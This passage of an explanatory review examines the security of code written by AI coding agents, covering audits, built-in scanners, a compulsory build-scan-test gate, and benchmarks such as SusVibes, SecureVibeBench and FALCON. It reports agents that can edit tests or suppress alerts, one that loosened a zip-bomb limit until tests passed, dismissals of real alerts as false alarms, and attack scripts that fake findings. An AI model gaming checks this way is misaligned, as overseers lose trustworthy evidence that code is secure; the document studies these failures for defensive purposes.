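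Such flaws are common in deployed software. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (Deng, Fan and Meng, 2026) audited 200 public web applications written almost entirely by Claude Code or the app builder Lovable. It confirmed 1,186 vulnerabilities, with at least one in 91 per cent of the applications. Broken access control was among the main problems. In an earlier case, sites built with Lovable had database rules so loose that strangers could read users' data. Tests of the application's functions could easily miss this fault because it was in the database policy.

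An agent with write access can edit tests, suppress alerts or switch off a rule in the analyser's settings. Some of these changes are legitimate, so a complete ban would block good repairs. It is safer to run the final checks with the original tests and settings, and to show a person every change the agent made to them.

### Built-in checks in current products

Products differ in who starts the check. GitHub's Copilot coding agent works on a task in the background and opens a pull request, a proposed change for people to review. In October 2025 GitHub began automatically checking the agent's changes with CodeQL and scanning them for leaked passwords and vulnerable packages. Copilot tries to fix any problems these checks find before it finishes. The checks are on by default, but repository administrators can turn them off.

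Semgrep offers its analyser to agents as a tool, through a standard interface called the Model Context Protocol. The agent decides whether and when to scan. A team can make the scan compulsory with a hook, a command that some agent software runs automatically at a fixed point, such as after every edit. Claude Code users can also ask the model for a security review with the built-in `/security-review` command.

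Other agents have had no security check by default. *SecureVibeBench* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) points out that the open-source agent OpenHands had tools for files and the web but none for security, and that its prompt did not mention code security.

### An agent behind a compulsory gate

CodeCureAgent lets its agent choose which files to read, search for every use of a variable and edit several files in one step, but the agent cannot skip the build, the scan or the tests.

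With GPT-4.1 mini, CodeCureAgent produced repairs or suppressions that passed this gate for 968 of 1,000 alerts. Without the gate and its feedback, only 751 of the changes would have passed the same checks. Joos and colleagues inspected the results for 291 alerts, one for each rule, and judged 86.3 per cent correct. Nearly half of the errors were real alerts that the agent had dismissed as false alarms.

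Some repairs spanned several files. In one project, SonarQube flagged a public field, which other code could change directly. The agent made the field private, added methods to read and set it, and updated a second source file and a test that used the old field. Only 36 of the 1,000 changes involved several files, and 27 of those (75 per cent) passed the gate, compared with 99.4 per cent of single-line changes.

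A security repair shows the value and the limit of the gate. SonarQube warned that a program unpacked archives without limiting their size, so a small "zip bomb" could expand until it exhausted the machine. The agent added limits on the file size and compression ratio. Its first attempts did not compile, and a later one raised a new alert about repeated text. The next version failed two tests because ordinary archives exceeded the compression limit, so the agent raised the limit until the tests passed. The tests checked that the program still accepted legitimate archives, but none checked whether the new limit would stop a zip bomb.

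The agent may also change a test if it considers the test wrong. In one repair, it replaced a fixed line ending with the operating system's own. A test that simulated Windows then failed because it split the output at the wrong character, so the agent corrected the test. That edit was sound, but the same permission would let an agent weaken a correct test.

Changes for 29 of the 31 security alerts passed the gate, but nobody attacked the resulting programs.

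### SusVibes

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, introduced SusVibes, a benchmark of 186 feature requests for real Python projects. The projects average 236,000 lines of code, and the reference solutions average 175 lines. The construction starts from vulnerabilities that developers had already fixed:

1. Find a commit that fixed a vulnerability and also changed the tests.
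2. Go back to the version just before the fix, in which the feature works but is insecure.
3. Have an agent remove the feature's code, and have a second agent write a request for the feature from the insecure version, so that the request gives no hint of the fix.
4. Use the tests that already existed to judge function, and the tests that came with the fix to judge security.

A task is valid only if the project fails both the functional and the security tests without the feature, passes only the functional tests with the insecure version, and passes both with the fixed version. People also checked the security tests and revised those that would reject a different but equally secure solution.

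One task asks for the function in the web framework Django that checks a password. A simplified version of the agent's code is:

```python
def verify_password(password, stored):
    if password is None or not is_usable(stored):
        return False                       # answers at once
    return hasher.verify(password, stored)
```

The function returns the right result, so the functional tests pass. But it returns much faster when there is no usable password, so an attacker who times the responses can work out which user names exist. The secure version does an equally slow dummy calculation before it returns `False`. A static analyser would probably not flag the flaw, because the code contains no dangerous call.

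The agents could run and revise their code, and the prompt included a reminder to consider security. SWE-agent, an open-source agent, passed the functional tests on 57.0 per cent of the tasks with Claude 4 Sonnet, but it produced code that was also secure on only 11.8 per cent of all tasks. Across 12 combinations of agent and model, the share of tasks with code that was both functional and secure ranged from 3.8 to 12.9 per cent.

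Those models date from 2025, but newer models show a similar gap. Kadam ran SusVibes in October 2026 with current frontier models, both closed and open-weight. Each model's pass rate was 38 to 44 percentage points higher on the functional tests than on the security tests, compared with a gap of 45 points for Claude 4 Sonnet with SWE-agent. Kadam also found that models with higher scores on ordinary repository tasks did better on SusVibes security, so the models are improving, but many of the additional working solutions are insecure.

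### SecureVibeBench

A vulnerability often stays in a project for a long time before someone fixes it, so the code just before the fix may differ from the code the developer was working on when they introduced the flaw. SecureVibeBench recreates that earlier state for 105 tasks from 41 C and C++ projects. Chen and colleagues first searched each project's history for commits that might have introduced the flaw. They then ran a program designed to trigger the flaw, and kept a commit only if the program failed before the commit, succeeded after it and failed again after the later fix. Of 4,993 vulnerabilities, 254 passed this stage.

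The agent starts from the version before the mistake and receives a description of the change the developer was making. Its code has to behave like the developer's version on the project's tests. For security, it has to resist the known attack and raise no new Semgrep alert.

The best combination, SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4.5, produced working code for 46.7 per cent of the tasks, and code that was both working and secure for 23.8 per cent. OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5 reached 19.0 per cent. The average over 15 combinations of open-source agents and models was 11.6 per cent. These rates cannot be compared with those on SusVibes, because the languages, flaws and tests differ.

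Using Semgrep as part of the oracle makes the secure rates somewhat too low. On average, 4.9 per cent of solutions resisted the known attack but failed because of a new Semgrep alert. When Chen and colleagues inspected 120 flagged programs, about half were not vulnerable, 39 per cent were risky only under certain conditions, and 11 per cent were clearly vulnerable. If the same shares apply to the 4.9 per cent, false alarms lowered the average secure rate by about 2 points. Flaws that neither the attack nor Semgrep detected would raise the rate.

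Some of the alerts were for risks in code that the agent had added without being asked. One task required a program to write a file to a temporary folder. The developer just wrote the file, but the agent first created the folder by passing `mkdir -p` to a shell, which Semgrep flagged as a possible command injection.

The task descriptions can also lead an agent to repeat the original vulnerability. One specified code that raised values below a minimum and used an assertion to ensure that they did not exceed a maximum. An assertion stops the program if its condition is false, so a hostile input could crash it. OpenHands with Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed the description literally and reproduced the vulnerability. Another agent went beyond the description and limited the value at both ends before the assertion, which prevented the crash.

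### What security hints changed

If agents only needed a warning, a hint about the likely flaw should close much of the gap. Zhao and colleagues tested two kinds of hint on SusVibes, using SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet. In one, the agent first chose the relevant CWE types from a list. In the other, the prompt named the CWE type that the task targets, which a real user would rarely know.

| Prompt | Works (%) | Works and is secure (%) |
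|---|---|---|
| General reminder | 57.0 | 11.8 |
| Agent chooses the CWE types | 50.0 | 14.5 |
| Prompt names the correct CWE type | 55.4 | 15.1 |

Even the correct hint added only about six secure solutions out of 186 tasks. When the agent chose the types itself, it produced about five more secure solutions and 13 fewer working ones. Some insecure solutions became secure, but some that had been both working and secure stopped working. The agent may have concentrated on security and missed ordinary requirements.

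The agent often listed the right type of flaw and still wrote vulnerable code. It selected an average of 7.2 types per task, while a task had an average of only 1.1 correct ones. Its selections included 56 per cent of the correct types for solutions that worked but were insecure, and 67 per cent for those that were secure.

Training has had a larger effect than hints. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen 3.5 35B on examples of secure coding, security planning and writing security tests. Its functional-and-secure rate rose by 11.5 percentage points on SusVibes tasks with types of weakness absent from the training data. But a version trained with guidance from security hints produced working code less often on both validation benchmarks, so training did not remove the conflict between security and function.

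### Feedback from attacks

The closest test of an outer security loop in repositories uses attacks instead of a static analyser. *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (Le, Jang and colleagues, 2026) describes FALCON, which checks an agent's patch before accepting it. A model writes short scripts that attack the functions the agent changed. FALCON runs them in an isolated environment and records what happens, such as which commands and files the program used. It then checks for crashes and signs of 21 kinds of attack, and a model judges the unclear cases. If an attack succeeds, the agent receives the script, the record and an explanation, and revises the patch, up to five times.

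An attack script can mislead by replacing the function it is supposed to test, or by performing the dangerous operation itself and then reporting a flaw. FALCON rejects such scripts, which made up 11.4 per cent of those written for SusVibes. If no valid attack remains, it records that it has no evidence instead of treating the code as secure.

Le and colleagues tested four models on SusVibes, each with three agents: SWE-agent, OpenCode and Claude Code. They scored the final code with the benchmark's own tests, and the table gives each model's average percentages.

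| Model | Works, without FALCON | Works, with FALCON | Works and is secure, without | Works and is secure, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 44.1 | 46.6 | 12.4 | 17.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.8 | 71.0 | 20.3 | 25.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 62.5 | 63.6 | 19.0 | 22.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 81.9 | 82.6 | 20.8 | 24.9 |

Unlike the hints, FALCON improved security for every model without reducing functionality on average. This is probably because a successful attack gives the agent a specific failure to fix, while the agent may not know how to handle a risk named in a hint. The gains were still small. With GPT-5.4, about 28 more of 558 runs ended with secure, working code, and 64 per cent of the working solutions remained insecure. FALCON also gave the agents extra attempts, which alone might explain part of the gain.

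Le and colleagues compared FALCON with CodeQL only on CWEval's single-function tasks. Over five rounds with GPT-5.4 mini, the share of programs that were both functional and secure rose by 25.2 points with FALCON and 6.7 points with CodeQL. When a model judged the source code instead, the share it rated secure rose by 16 points, but the hidden tests showed no improvement.

CodeQL might do better in a repository, where it can follow a visitor's input from a real web request through several files. It would still miss many flaws like the one in `verify_password`. Its alerts could also disrupt working code, as Kadam's loop did when it lowered Claude Opus 5.5's score on DeepSWE's repository tasks. To separate these effects, an experiment on SusVibes would need to compare an agent that can call CodeQL, an agent that must pass a CodeQL gate, and an agent that gets the same number of extra attempts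 without CodeQL.
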